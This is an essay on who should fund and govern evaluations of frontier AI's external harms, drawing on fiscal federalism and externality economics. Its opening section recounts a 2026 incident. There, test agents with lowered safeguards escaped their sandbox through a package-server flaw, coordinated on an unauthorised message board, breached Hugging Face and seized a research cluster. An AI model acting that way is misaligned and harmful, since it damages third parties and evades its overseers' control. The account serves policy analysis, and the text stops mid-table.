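# Who should pay for and govern the evaluation of external harms from frontier AI

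## External harms, evaluation and the four roles to be assigned

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can harm people who did not build them, buy them or agree to the risk. Finding out how likely such harms are costs money, and making them less likely also costs money. Someone also has to choose what to test, decide how much risk is acceptable and act when a test goes badly. How to divide these costs and decisions is an open question in AI policy, and much of it depends on the people who would bear the harm.

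### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack computer systems, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The models ran as agents, able to issue commands and work through long tasks on their own, in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI left off the filters that keep its public models from high-risk hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and agents stuck on their tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They got out of OpenAI's network and, over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, deep into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

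No human directed the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used a shared, unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Jacobs reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment rather than a new kind of attacker. On either account, the loss began with a test that OpenAI ran on its own machines with safeguards it had lowered.

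Hugging Face bore most of the loss outside OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and told the police. The rebuilding covered around a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a post-mortem from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The agents reached only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the exercises, according to a Hugging Face statement included in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Others outside OpenAI were less affected. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The agents later took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI says its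 customers lost neither data nor service.

Hugging Face investigated first, without knowing who had attacked it. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to it only on 20 July. OpenAI then ran an inquiry with the security company CrowdStrike and asked METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, for a separate analysis. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, without payment from OpenAI, as METR (2026) reported. OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the planned remedies. The outsiders with the closest view of the agents could therefore explain the agents' behaviour,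 but had no remit to establish how much damage it had done.

### Externalities and public goods

What happened to Hugging Face is an example of what economists call an externality. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote that when a laboratory's test imposes costs on third parties, "that is a classic externality." An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone who had no part in the decision to undertake it, and that the decision-maker has no financial reason to count. An external harm from a frontier model is, more narrowly, a loss to people who are neither the developer (the company that trains the model and decides on its release) nor its customers in the transaction that caused the loss. A customer whose own AI agent deletes his files may suffer a serious loss, but it is not an external harm because he chose to deal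 with the company.

A company that causes harm often bears part of the cost itself. OpenAI did so after the breach, when it delayed training runs and spent heavily on new controls. The externality is the cost that remained with others. Externalities can also be positive. The agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial package server, and OpenAI reported it to the vendor. Every other company that runs Artifactory stands to benefit from the repair without paying for it.

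Benefits of that sort are described by a second term, public good. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep it from people who have not paid. A flood barrier, for example, protects even the neighbours who refused to contribute, without reducing anyone else's protection. But each neighbour does best by letting the others pay, and if enough of them reason that way, the barrier won't be built.

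Safety at the source has this property. If OpenAI makes its agents less likely to break out, every company with a server on the internet is a little safer, and OpenAI cannot withhold that safety from any particular company. Better security on Hugging Face's own servers is closer to an ordinary private purchase, because it mainly protects Hugging Face and its users. Both measures would have helped in July, which is one reason it is not obvious who should have paid.

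### Evaluation and mitigation

Evaluation means testing a model, its safeguards or its developer's practices to estimate the harm the model could cause. ExploitGym tests what a model can do without safeguards restricting it. A tester who tries to get forbidden help past a model's filters is evaluating safeguards. An evaluation of practices examines whether the developer's sandboxes would contain a model and how quickly staff would notice if they did not. An evaluation of OpenAI's practices before July could have helped Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know the board existed.

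Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model's release and describes the tests, the findings and the safeguards. OpenAI said that the more advanced of the models involved here was an internal research prototype it had never meant to offer to the public, so there was no planned release for a system card to accompany. The harm came from the evaluation itself rather than from customers using the model. Anyone who proposes more testing to address external harm has to consider that a poorly contained test of dangerous abilities can cause it.

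Mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of a harm, from filtering a model's answers to delaying its release. After the breach, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, reduced internet access and secured the prototype's weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Hugging Face put stricter controls on its own clusters. Mitigation can also burden bystanders. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender handling malicious code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It said it did not regard this as an argument against safety measures.

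### Where the harm falls

In July the loss fell mainly on one firm, which could work out what had happened, add up its losses and contact the company responsible. Many potential harms would instead be spread across many people. An agent that stopped a town's water pumps would hurt the residents of one place, who share a council and can meet in person. An attack on a payment network might spread losses across a whole country, with most households losing too little to sue over. If a model helped someone make and release a dangerous virus, people would fall ill around the world, most of them under governments with no authority over the developer. Future people are in the worst position because they do not exist yet and so cannot pay, vote, sue or bargain. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would deprive later generations of life or leave them with much poorer lives.

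Harm in one category can spread to another. The agents reached what Hugging Face called its "source-control supply chain", the systems that hold and distribute its code. Hugging Face found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, but if the agents had altered one, the harm could have spread from a single firm to anyone who installed the package, in any country. Knowing where a developer runs a test, or which system an agent breaks into first, does not reliably predict who the bearers (the people, firms or governments on whom the harm falls) will be.

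### Four roles

When people ask who should be "responsible" for a frontier model, they may mean any of four roles: bearing the harm, paying for evaluation and mitigation, carrying out the evaluation, or deciding what is tested and what follows from the result. Distinguishing these roles makes the disputes after the breach easier to follow.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, did not sue OpenAI but asked it for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, so that developers and researchers could build better defences. When Jacobs wrote, OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither. By providing the computing power, OpenAI would have paid for mitigation across the whole field, but Hugging Face would still have borne its own loss. Compensation would have shifted that loss to OpenAI. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack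 of Hugging Face?*, doubts that a court would readily order compensation under present American law, since Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI had been negligent.

A public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", alluding to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders had urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The accusation concerns who pays for mitigation, because a company that hardens its servers against other people's agents has to spend its own money on a risk it did not create. The group has asked the court for an injunction against unauthorised access and against practices that threaten serious harm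 to the public, which would let a judge make some of the decisions OpenAI now makes for itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

METR's proposal concerns a different role, leading or reviewing the investigation of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to do this, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. A developer could accept all of that and still decide for itself what to do about the findings. Who pays the researchers would also remain unsettled.

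Older industries have split these roles in ways that now seem ordinary. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crashes new cars into barriers and publishes ratings. Car insurers fund it, and have their own reason to, since they pay out when cars crash. The institute's engineers design and run the tests. The people who get hurt are drivers, passengers and pedestrians, who have no vote on the test programme. The institute cannot take a car off the road. Carmakers choose whether to redesign after a poor rating, and a federal agency sets the legal minimum for safety.

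Medicines follow another pattern. Since the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees for reviewing their applications, on top of the money it gets from Congress. The companies also pay for most of the clinical trials that supply the evidence. The agency's staff judge that evidence and decide whether the drug may go on sale, so that paying part of the bill gives an applicant no vote on the outcome, at least on paper. If the agency gets it wrong, patients suffer. (Patients are the drug's customers, so most of this harm is not external, but the division of roles is the same.)

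### Who benefits from an evaluation

It is harder to see who benefits from an evaluation than who pays for it, because an evaluation produces knowledge. METR and Redwood published 91 pages on the July incident. Any developer can read them and check its own sandboxes for the same weakness. One developer's reading does not use up the document for others, and OpenAI can no longer keep the contents from a rival. If, to use invented figures, such a study cost $1 million and a thousand firms each gained $5,000 from reading it, their combined gain would be $5 million. Yet no single firm would commission the study, and each would prefer that the others did.

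Knowledge of this kind is only partly a public good, because the developer can keep it from others until someone publishes it. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI supplied, but outside readers see only their conclusions and selected passages. Secrecy can be justified, since details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers as much as defenders. Part of the knowledge's value is also private from the start. OpenAI learned which features of its training had encouraged the agents to cheat, and it can use that to build better products. A developer therefore has some reason to fund evaluation voluntarily, but less reason to fund tests that matter mainly to people outside the company, or to publish the results.

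Two principles from economics appear to give different answers about whether the people who bear external harms from frontier models should pay for evaluation and mitigation, govern them, do both, or do neither. Fiscal equivalence, a principle of the economist Mancur Olson, holds that those who benefit from a collective good should be the same people who pay for it and decide on it. People at risk of harm benefit when it becomes less likely, so this principle seems to imply that they should both pay and govern. Externality correction holds that the party whose activity produces a harm should bear its cost. That seems to imply that the developer should pay, but it leaves open who should govern.

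## Fiscal equivalence: matching those who benefit, pay and decide

A street lamp helps the people on one street, while an army protects a whole country. Olson (1969), in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*, asked which government should provide which of these goods. To answer, he compared the area where people benefit from a collective good with the territory of the jurisdiction that provides it (a jurisdiction is a body that can tax its members and decide for them). He distinguished three cases.

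A spillover is a benefit or harm that falls outside the jurisdiction whose decision produced it. When a town cleans its stretch of a river, for example, towns downstream also get cleaner water, though they neither pay for the work nor vote on it. The town's voters weigh the full cost against only their own share of the benefit, so they choose to do too little cleaning.

In other cases, the benefit covers only part of the jurisdiction. Suppose a national government proposes a sea wall to protect one coastal district. Most voters would pay for it and get nothing from it, so they may reject it even if it is worth far more to the district than it costs the country. Economists call this mismatch an "internality". Von Hagen (2002), in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, describes the resulting losses as similar to those from spillovers.

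When the two areas coincide, the voters who decide on a good receive all of its benefit and pay all of its cost. Olson called this match fiscal equivalence. Because goods differ in how far their benefits reach, he concluded that each good with its own boundaries needs its own government. The principle therefore favours neither central nor local government in general.

Later writers have used the term in narrower and wider ways. The narrower use requires only that those who benefit also pay. *Führt fiskalische Äquivalenz zu einer effizienten Allokation* ("Does fiscal equivalence lead to an efficient allocation"; Borck, 2003) contrasts this with what the economist Charles Blankart calls institutional congruence, a constitutional rule under which the people who benefit and pay also decide. For frontier models, a levy on every company with a server, which a national agency then spent as it saw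 fit, would meet the narrower standard but not the wider one, because the companies would not decide how the money was spent.

### Benefit areas, local choice and single-purpose governments

The economist Richard Musgrave reached a similar rule in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism* (1971). He sorted public services by the size of their "benefit area", which may be a neighbourhood, a region or a nation, and argued that the residents of that area should set the budget and pay for it. He called this the principle of reciprocity and applied it to taxes as well as services. If a town taxes a factory whose owners live elsewhere, outsiders pay for part of the town's services, and its residents will want too many of them. Musgrave left redistribution to the national government, because rich residents would leave a town that taxed them heavily to help the poor, and poor people would move in.

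Wallace Oates's 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism* examines what people lose when a central government provides the same amount of a good everywhere. His decentralization theorem says that if a good has no spillovers and is no cheaper to provide centrally, people are at least as well off, and typically better off, when each jurisdiction has the amount that is efficient for it than when all have the same amount. Suppose one region would do best with 8 units of some protection and another with 4, and that in both regions each additional unit is worth $10 million less than the one before. A central government that gave each region 6 units would cost them $40 million between them. The gain from local choice comes entirely from differences in what regions want or need, whereas Olson's argument would hold even if everyone wanted the same thing.

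A central government could vary what it provides from place to place. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two reasons why it seldom does this well: it knows too little about each place, and voters press for equal treatment. Von Hagen thinks central governments are less constrained than they appear. West Germany's federal government, for example, defended the eastern part of its territory more heavily than the western part.

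Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger extended Olson's principle by proposing "functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions", each of which would provide one service over whatever area suited it. A household might belong to one body for schools and to another, with different borders, for universities. Frey and Eichenberger also went beyond Olson in expecting competition among these bodies to improve their performance. Casella and Frey (1992), in *Federalism and clubs*, had already argued that markets and the institutions that provide public goods should develop together, because private decisions depend on public goods. On that reasoning, a market for AI models that spans many countries would need institutions of a similar reach.

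### How a partial share leads to too little evaluation

An example with invented figures, all in millions of dollars, shows how much a mismatch can cost. In it, a jurisdiction buys q units of evaluation a year. Each unit costs 20 and might be a team that tests whether new models can break into computer networks. The marginal benefit, which is what one more unit is worth to everyone it protects, is 100 − 10q. It falls from 100 at the start to zero at ten units, because the first tests find the worst flaws.

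Everyone together does best by buying until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

100 − 10q = 20, so q = 8.

Eight units bring a total benefit of 480 and cost 160, which leaves a net benefit of 320.

Now let one jurisdiction decide and pay while receiving only a share s of the benefit. It stops buying when its own share of the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

s × (100 − 10q) = 20, so q = 10 − 2/s.

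A jurisdiction that receives 40% of the benefit stops at q = 5, because a further unit would be worth 50 in total but only 20 to the people who would pay for it. The net benefit falls to 275. A jurisdiction that receives 20% of the benefit buys none, because even the first unit is worth no more to it than it costs.

| Jurisdiction's share of the benefit | Its share of the cost | Units bought | Net benefit to everyone |
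|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8 | 320 |
| 80% | 100% | 7.5 | 319 |
| 40% | 100% | 5 | 275 |
| 25% | 100% | 2 | 140 |
| 20% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 8 | 320 |

Small spillovers cause little loss here. A jurisdiction that receives 80% of the benefit loses less than 0.5% of the possible gain, but the loss grows quickly once most of the benefit goes to outsiders.

The last row shows the standard remedy, a matching grant. A higher government, whose territory includes the outsiders, pays a fixed percentage of what the lower one spends. If the grant covers 60% of the cost, each unit costs the jurisdiction 8. It then buys until 0.4 × (100 − 10q) = 8, which again gives q = 8. The correct percentage is the share of the benefit that goes to outsiders.

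*Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) expresses the grant as a matching rate, t/(1 − t), where t is the share of spending that the higher government should cover. If t is 0.6, the higher government adds $1.50 to every dollar the jurisdiction spends of its own money, and if t is 0.9, it adds $9. The rate grows without limit as t approaches 1, and the review concludes that the higher government would then have to take over the service.

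In the example, the outsiders might reasonably object to paying for the grant. When the jurisdiction bought five units on its own, they received a benefit of 225 without paying. If they finance the grant through their taxes, their benefit rises to 288 but they pay 96, so they end up 33 worse off, while the jurisdiction gains 78. A grant that covered only the three additional units would cost the outsiders 36 and leave both sides better off. But to design it, the higher government would have to know that the jurisdiction would have bought five units anyway, and the jurisdiction has an incentive to claim that it would have bought fewer.

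Von Hagen considers this information problem serious. Local governments can misstate their costs, their preferences and the size of the spillovers, and he cites a study of American federal grants that found only a very weak link between spillovers and grants. Grants do change spending, however. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which Canadian provinces cut the subsidised spending, relative to other provinces, after the federal government capped its matching grants. They also warn that governments can enter other expenses under the subsidised heading. An evaluation budget would be prone to this, since a state could relabel routine security work on its own computers as evaluation. The review found no empirical study that measures whether matching grants leave people better off overall.

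### When most voters are not exposed

A larger jurisdiction takes in more of the people who benefit, but it may also take in many who do not. Suppose that the benefits in the example all go to 5% of a country's people, who live in a few towns where AI agents could easily break into the water company's control system. Everyone in the country pays an equal tax for the tests. The other 95% would pay 152 of the 160 that eight units cost and gain nothing. If they vote only in their own interest, the country buys no tests and the towns lose the whole net benefit of 320. (Voters do sometimes pay to protect strangers, so a flat refusal is the extreme case.)

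The towns would do better to pay the 160 themselves, if they have it. The Forum of Federations' *Work Session Proceedings* describes a meeting at which supporters of fiscal federalism acknowledged a tension between making each jurisdiction pay its own way and treating very different jurisdictions fairly. Musgrave's answer was fiscal equalisation, in which jurisdictions that can easily meet their needs transfer money to those that cannot. He thought that a federation needed either these transfers or enough central government redistribution between individuals to work properly.

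If the exposed towns control the decision while the whole country pays, they buy too many units. Each unit costs them only 1, so they buy 9.9, and the net benefit falls by about 18, from 320 to about 302. That is much less than the 320 lost when the majority refuses. The comparison depends on the example's assumption that nobody has any use for more than ten units. If the exposed group could also delay a model that many other people would find useful, its mistakes could cause much larger losses. Overproduction is also a risk in real public services. According to *Fiscal Equivalence*, an article on the financing of local police and courts, it can readily occur when people do not benefit equally from those services.

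A jurisdiction that contains everyone who benefits, and nobody else, may still choose the wrong amount. In Borck's model, two regions benefit from a public good, an income tax pays for it, and voters choose the quantity by majority. When people value the good equally, the voter with the middle income is decisive. Because a few people earn a great deal, the middle income is usually below the average, so this voter pays less than an average share of the cost and votes for too much. If the decisive voter in the evaluation example paid three quarters of an average share, the country would buy 8.5 units. The harm in that example is slight, but Borck also finds conditions under which a vote of both regions gives a worse result than a vote of one. He concludes that fiscal equivalence is neither necessary nor sufficient for an efficient result when voters differ in income.

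His ideal remedy is a tax that charges each person according to what an additional unit is worth to them. Tiebout (1961), in *Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization*, assumed such taxes from the start. To fund evaluation this way, a government would need to know how much a slightly lower chance of a cyberattack or an epidemic is worth to each resident, and most residents could not say.

### The benefit area of an evaluation

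An evaluation lowers a risk before anyone knows who will be harmed, so it benefits everyone exposed to that risk, a much larger group than the eventual victims. For a cyberattack, that group includes almost every organisation with a computer on the internet. Before July 2026, few people would have listed Hugging Face among those who stood to gain from a better test of OpenAI's sandboxes.

The exposure is uneven, and distance explains little of it. A hospital in Lyon and a bank in Ohio that run the same package server may share a weakness that their neighbours lack. Frey and Eichenberger's single-purpose bodies suit this pattern better than Musgrave's benefit areas, since each body could be made up of organisations that use the same software. But nobody could have listed the members in advance. Other users of Artifactory learned that they shared an exposure only after someone had found the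 flaw that let the agents out. In such cases, the organisations that should have been paying for an evaluation can be identified only from its results.

Noise from the data centres where developers train and run their models comes much closer to Olson's match. The cooling fans disturb people within earshot, who probably share a local council. The council can measure the noise, pay for the measurements out of local taxes and set a limit. A test of a model's hacking abilities does not measure fan noise, so residents need a separate evaluation, which they can organise without help from a national government.

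Even so, a single building can have several benefit areas. If it takes water from a river, people throughout the river basin have an interest, and if it pushes up the price of electricity, so do customers across the grid. The tax revenue, however, goes to the town where the building stands. That town may accept the noise for the money, while people just outside its border hear the same fans and receive nothing. The incentive to attract such buildings can also harm places much further away. Agrawal and colleagues describe a comparison of six areas of American policy in which the subsidies that states use to lure firms from one another called for the strongest negative correction, meaning that a central government should discourage them.

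For a pandemic, the benefit area is the whole world, including people not yet born, and no government covers it. On the figures above, a country deciding alone that received a tenth of the world's benefit would buy no evaluation, and there is no world government to offer it a 90% grant. The result also depends on the stakes. If the first unit of evaluation were worth 10,000 to the world instead of 100, the same country would value it at 1,000 and would pay 20 for it, though it would still buy less evaluation than the world needs. A large country may therefore have good reason to fund tests of whether models can help make a virus, even though most of the benefit goes to foreigners.

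Some defences against a pandemic remain local. Agrawal and colleagues observe that gaps in what central governments know create reasons for local action, although many people see infectious disease as a matter for national and supranational coordination. For example, a city's doctors may be the first to notice an unusual illness. But testing what a model will reveal about viruses requires no local knowledge, because the answer is the same wherever the test takes place.

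### Membership and the cost of many jurisdictions

Olson's match lasts only as long as the same people remain in the jurisdiction. Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that movement could help, because households would reveal what they wanted by choosing the town whose taxes and services suited them. The evidence is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues cite one study in which people moved into areas where toxic pollution had fallen, and another in which communities grew more alike over time, the opposite of what Tiebout's sorting should produce.

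Free choice of membership works badly for evaluation. A household that leaves a school district loses its place at the school, but a company that left a body funding cyber evaluations would keep most of the protection. The competition that Frey and Eichenberger wanted would therefore drain the body of money. Its managers could persuade some companies to stay by reserving early warnings of software flaws for paying members, but everyone else would then remain open to attack for longer. Compulsory payment would keep the body funded, but it would also remove the threat of members leaving, which was supposed to discipline the managers.

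Running many jurisdictions also takes money and attention. Musgrave saw that his own principle would make each person a member of several "service clubs", some covering a few streets and others a thousand miles. He thought such a system would be exceedingly complex, and perhaps undesirable even if it were feasible. Voters who decide on each service separately cannot trade less of one for more of another. Existing borders are also products of history, and few match the area that any service covers.

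France, which required every town to join an inter-municipal body, provides some evidence on the cost. These bodies handle services such as water and waste collection, while the towns keep other tasks. A study of 36,000 French municipalities, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, found that the bodies raised the average local tax bill by 35%. Part of that money may have bought better services, so the figure does not measure waste. Another study found that local services declined in rural towns that joined only when the law forced them to, because the new bodies concentrated facilities such as libraries in larger towns.

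Duplication would be especially wasteful in frontier evaluation because each evaluator needs scarce specialists, expensive computing and access to confidential systems. Once one competent body has established what a model can do, a second body repeating the work provides a useful check, but a fiftieth adds almost nothing. Tiebout (1961) allowed for a central government to set up one agency per public good, with branches where efficiency requires more than one site. That would suit evaluation better than dozens of independent testers, though the people in each branch's area would lose separate control over evaluation.

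Oates had a more basic objection, which was that a system with no spillovers can hardly exist. He used the term "perfect correspondence" for the ideal in which each public good comes from a government whose members are exactly the people who consume it. He considered this arrangement efficient, but it would take almost as many governments as there are goods, and their borders would have to move whenever people or technologies did. A decade earlier, Musgrave (1961), in *Approaches to a Fiscal Theory of Political Federalism*, had assumed away both spillovers and taxes that fall on outsiders to simplify his analysis, and conceded that these assumptions were "rather heroic".

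A looser rule survives the objection. Oates (2002) recommends, as a guideline rather than a principle, the lowest level of government whose territory covers the benefits and costs of a service. The table above suggests that an approximate fit is often good enough, because a government that captures four fifths of the benefit does almost as well as one that captures all of it. Such a government usually exists for data centre noise. A large country may capture a substantial share of the benefit for cyberattacks, but no country comes close for pandemics.

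Choosing a higher level of government has a drawback when places differ in what they need. Agrawal and colleagues cite a model in which local provision is better when spillovers are weak and central provision is better when they are strong. But in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007), stronger spillovers can narrow the advantage of central provision if local governments were already spending more than the centre would, because residents then gain more from their neighbours' spending. Von Hagen suggests dividing the task as a compromise. For example, a national government could require a minimum set of tests for every frontier model, and a state with an unusually exposed water system could pay for more.

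All of these calculations treat lower risk as a service that somebody buys, much as residents buy street lighting. But a developer creates the risk that an evaluation of its model is meant to reduce, whereas nobody causes the darkness that street lighting relieves. The theory of fiscal equivalence leaves open whether the people at risk should have to pay to reduce a risk that someone else created.

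## Externality correction: charging the party that causes the harm

A developer that must pay for the harm its models do has a financial reason to prevent it, and the people at risk do not have to fund the prevention themselves. Economists call this correcting, or internalising, the externality. But people use "make the polluter pay" to mean several rules, which can require different parties to pay for testing the same model.

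### A test that the developer would skip

Suppose that a developer is about to release a model with a 2% chance of a serious fault. The fault would cost outsiders $5 billion and the developer itself $50 million. A test that costs $20 million would find 60% of such faults in time to repair them. (The figures are invented, and the repair is free.)

The test lowers the chance of the loss by 60% of 2%, which is 1.2 percentage points. Its value to everyone is that reduction multiplied by the whole loss:

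0.012 × $5,050 million = $60.6 million

That is about three times what the test costs. But the developer's share of the value is only 0.012 × $50 million, or $0.6 million, so it would lose $19.4 million by testing. If nobody charges it for the outsiders' loss, it skips the test. The outsiders then face an expected loss (the chance of the loss times its size) of $100 million, instead of $40 million with the test.

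### Pigou's charge on marginal damage

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described the general problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He distinguished an activity's private net product, which is what it yields to the person who does it, from its social net product, which is what it yields to society. According to *Pigou on externalities*, a course text, businesses do too much of an activity when they can push part of its cost onto others, and too little when they cannot turn its benefits into income.

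A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to marginal external damage, the additional harm to others from one more unit of an activity. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm. The first steer destroys $1 of crops a year, the second another $2 and the third another $3. Suppose also that each steer earns the rancher $2.50 a year. If he pays nothing for the crops, he keeps all three. If he pays for the damage each additional steer does, he stops at two, because the third would cost him more than it earns. If he instead pays a fixed fee of $2 a head, the average damage for a herd of three, he still keeps the third steer, because he makes 50 cents on it even though it destroys $3 of crops.

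A Pigouvian charge on the model would equal the outsiders' expected loss. The developer would owe $100 million for an untested model and, on average, $40 million for a tested one. Testing would save the developer $60 million in charges, so it would buy the test voluntarily.

Pigou was less confident in such charges than the label "Pigouvian" suggests. According to Knowledge Problem's *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian*, he did not believe politicians would get the calculations right. Coase found Pigou's own account so obscure that he directed much of his criticism at the "Pigovian tradition", his term for the version economists had passed on to their students by word of mouth.

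### Coase on bargaining and reciprocal harm

Coase used the cattle to show that a charge might be unnecessary. Suppose the rancher owes the farmer nothing. The third steer earns the rancher $2.50 and costs the farmer $3, so both are better off if the farmer pays the rancher $2.75 to remove it. The second steer costs the farmer only $2, less than the rancher would accept to remove it, so it stays. The herd ends up at two, as it did under the charge. The law affects how much money each of them ends up with, but not the number of cattle.

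Coase also objected to the usual picture of one party harming another. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door. Stopping the machines would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner, so Coase called the problem reciprocal and thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. A rule that delays a model likewise imposes a loss on the people who would have used it. That loss should be weighed against the harm the rule prevents, even if the developer is plainly at fault.

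Bargaining has its own costs because, as Coase noted, the parties have to find one another, explain what they want, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In the test example, the developer would agree to test for any payment above $19.4 million, and the outsiders would gain $60 million. If a single bank stood to lose the whole $5 billion, it and the developer would probably reach a deal. If a million households shared the risk equally, each would gain $60 from the test and would have to contribute at least $19.40. The bargain would fail if arranging it cost more than $40.60 per household. Many households would also hold back in the hope that others would pay.

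*Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, a commentary on Coase's article, notes that economists took most interest in its first four sections. Those sections assume that bargaining is free, which Coase called a very unrealistic assumption. When bargaining is expensive, the parties may never negotiate a better arrangement, so the law's initial assignment of rights can determine the outcome. Coase therefore wanted governments to compare the total results of the available arrangements. One of these is direct regulation, such as an order to install a smoke-prevention device, and regulation has administrative costs too.

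### The least-cost avoider

Charging the party that physically causes a harm can lead to the wrong precaution. Coase imagined a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. The owner could prevent it with a device that costs $90 a year, while the neighbours could avoid it for $40 by moving away or taking precautions. If the owner were charged $100, he would install the device, and society would spend $50 a year more than necessary. Coase suggested that the neighbours should then also be taxed for the cost their presence imposes on the factory. A single charge could work if the government based it on the fall in the total value of production, but Coase could not imagine how anyone would collect the information needed to calculate it.

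In his 1970 book on accident law, *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should seek to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Where bargaining is impractical, this is a reason to place the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply. In the smoke example, that means the neighbours. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. This version of the question suits new technology better.

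The developer can usually prevent harm from a fault inside a model at the lowest cost, because it holds the weights and training records and can repair the fault once for everybody. If a thousand exposed companies each had to spend $100,000 on new defences to get the same protection as a $20 million test provides, they would spend $100 million in total. But a company that has ignored a free security update for months could have avoided the loss more cheaply than any developer.

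OpenAI, Hugging Face and the vendor of Artifactory, the package server with the flaw, could each have done something to prevent the July breach, and it is not clear which could have done so at the lowest cost. Making one of them pay for everything may weaken the others' reasons to take care. A victim who receives full compensation has less reason to guard against the harm. If the developer pays the government instead, the victim bears the loss and so still has a reason to prevent it. Coase complained that economists generally treated paying the victim and paying the government as identical.

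### The polluter-pays principle

The slogan comes from environmental policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle in 1972 to stop governments from distorting trade by subsidising their own industries' pollution controls. The OECD's *Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972) define the principle narrowly. Public authorities decide what is necessary to keep the environment "in an acceptable state", and the polluter bears the cost of carrying it out. A polluter can therefore satisfy the principle without paying anything to anyone, as the OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002) points out.

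The 1972 principle differs from Pigou's rule. If a government ordered the $20 million test, the principle would require the developer to pay for the test but not for the $40 million of expected harm that remained. A Pigouvian charge would cover that harm too. If no government ordered the test, the 1972 principle would not oblige the developer to run it.

Later texts broadened the principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, refers to "the cost of pollution" in general. The OECD report distinguishes a strict sense, which covers only the costs of preventing and controlling pollution, from a broad sense, which adds damage payments and environmental taxes. It found no binding international instrument that clearly set out the broad sense.

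Whether the principle covers testing and monitoring depends on who does the work. If the authorities require a company to test its own plant, the test is a preventive measure, so the company pays for it even under the strict version of the principle. It is less clear whether the company must also pay for the government's own measurement and inspection. According to the report, "certain formulations" of the principle include measurement, surveillance, supervision and inspection because they are part of pollution control.

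The clearest text is a 1989 OECD recommendation on accidents at hazardous installations. Under it, the general budget normally covers the authorities' costs, but authorities may charge hazardous plants fees, including for detailed inspections and special licensing procedures. The work must be reasonable and directly connected with preventing or controlling accidents at the plant. Operators may also pool certain financial risks through insurance or a common fund. The recommendation covers fixed installations such as chemical plants, so it extends to frontier models only by analogy, but the analogy is close. A government could bill a developer for inspecting its sandboxes, but would have a weaker case for billing it for general research on AI. A 1974 OECD recommendation also allows some public aid for experiments with new pollution-control technology, which would correspond to grants for inventing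 new kinds of evaluation.

The OECD texts of the 1970s left "polluter" undefined because its meaning seemed obvious. The European Commission preferred to place the cost at whatever point offered the best administrative and economic solution. The party that pays therefore need not be the one that released the pollutant, which brings the polluter-pays principle close to Calabresi's rule.

### Which charges make the developer test

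A government that wants the developer to run the test can choose among many charges. The table shows the developer's total expected cost under several of them, in millions of dollars, including the cost of the test and the developer's own possible loss. In the last three rows, the developer owes the charge only if the fault harms outsiders.

| Charge | Cost without the test | Cost with the test | Does the developer test? |
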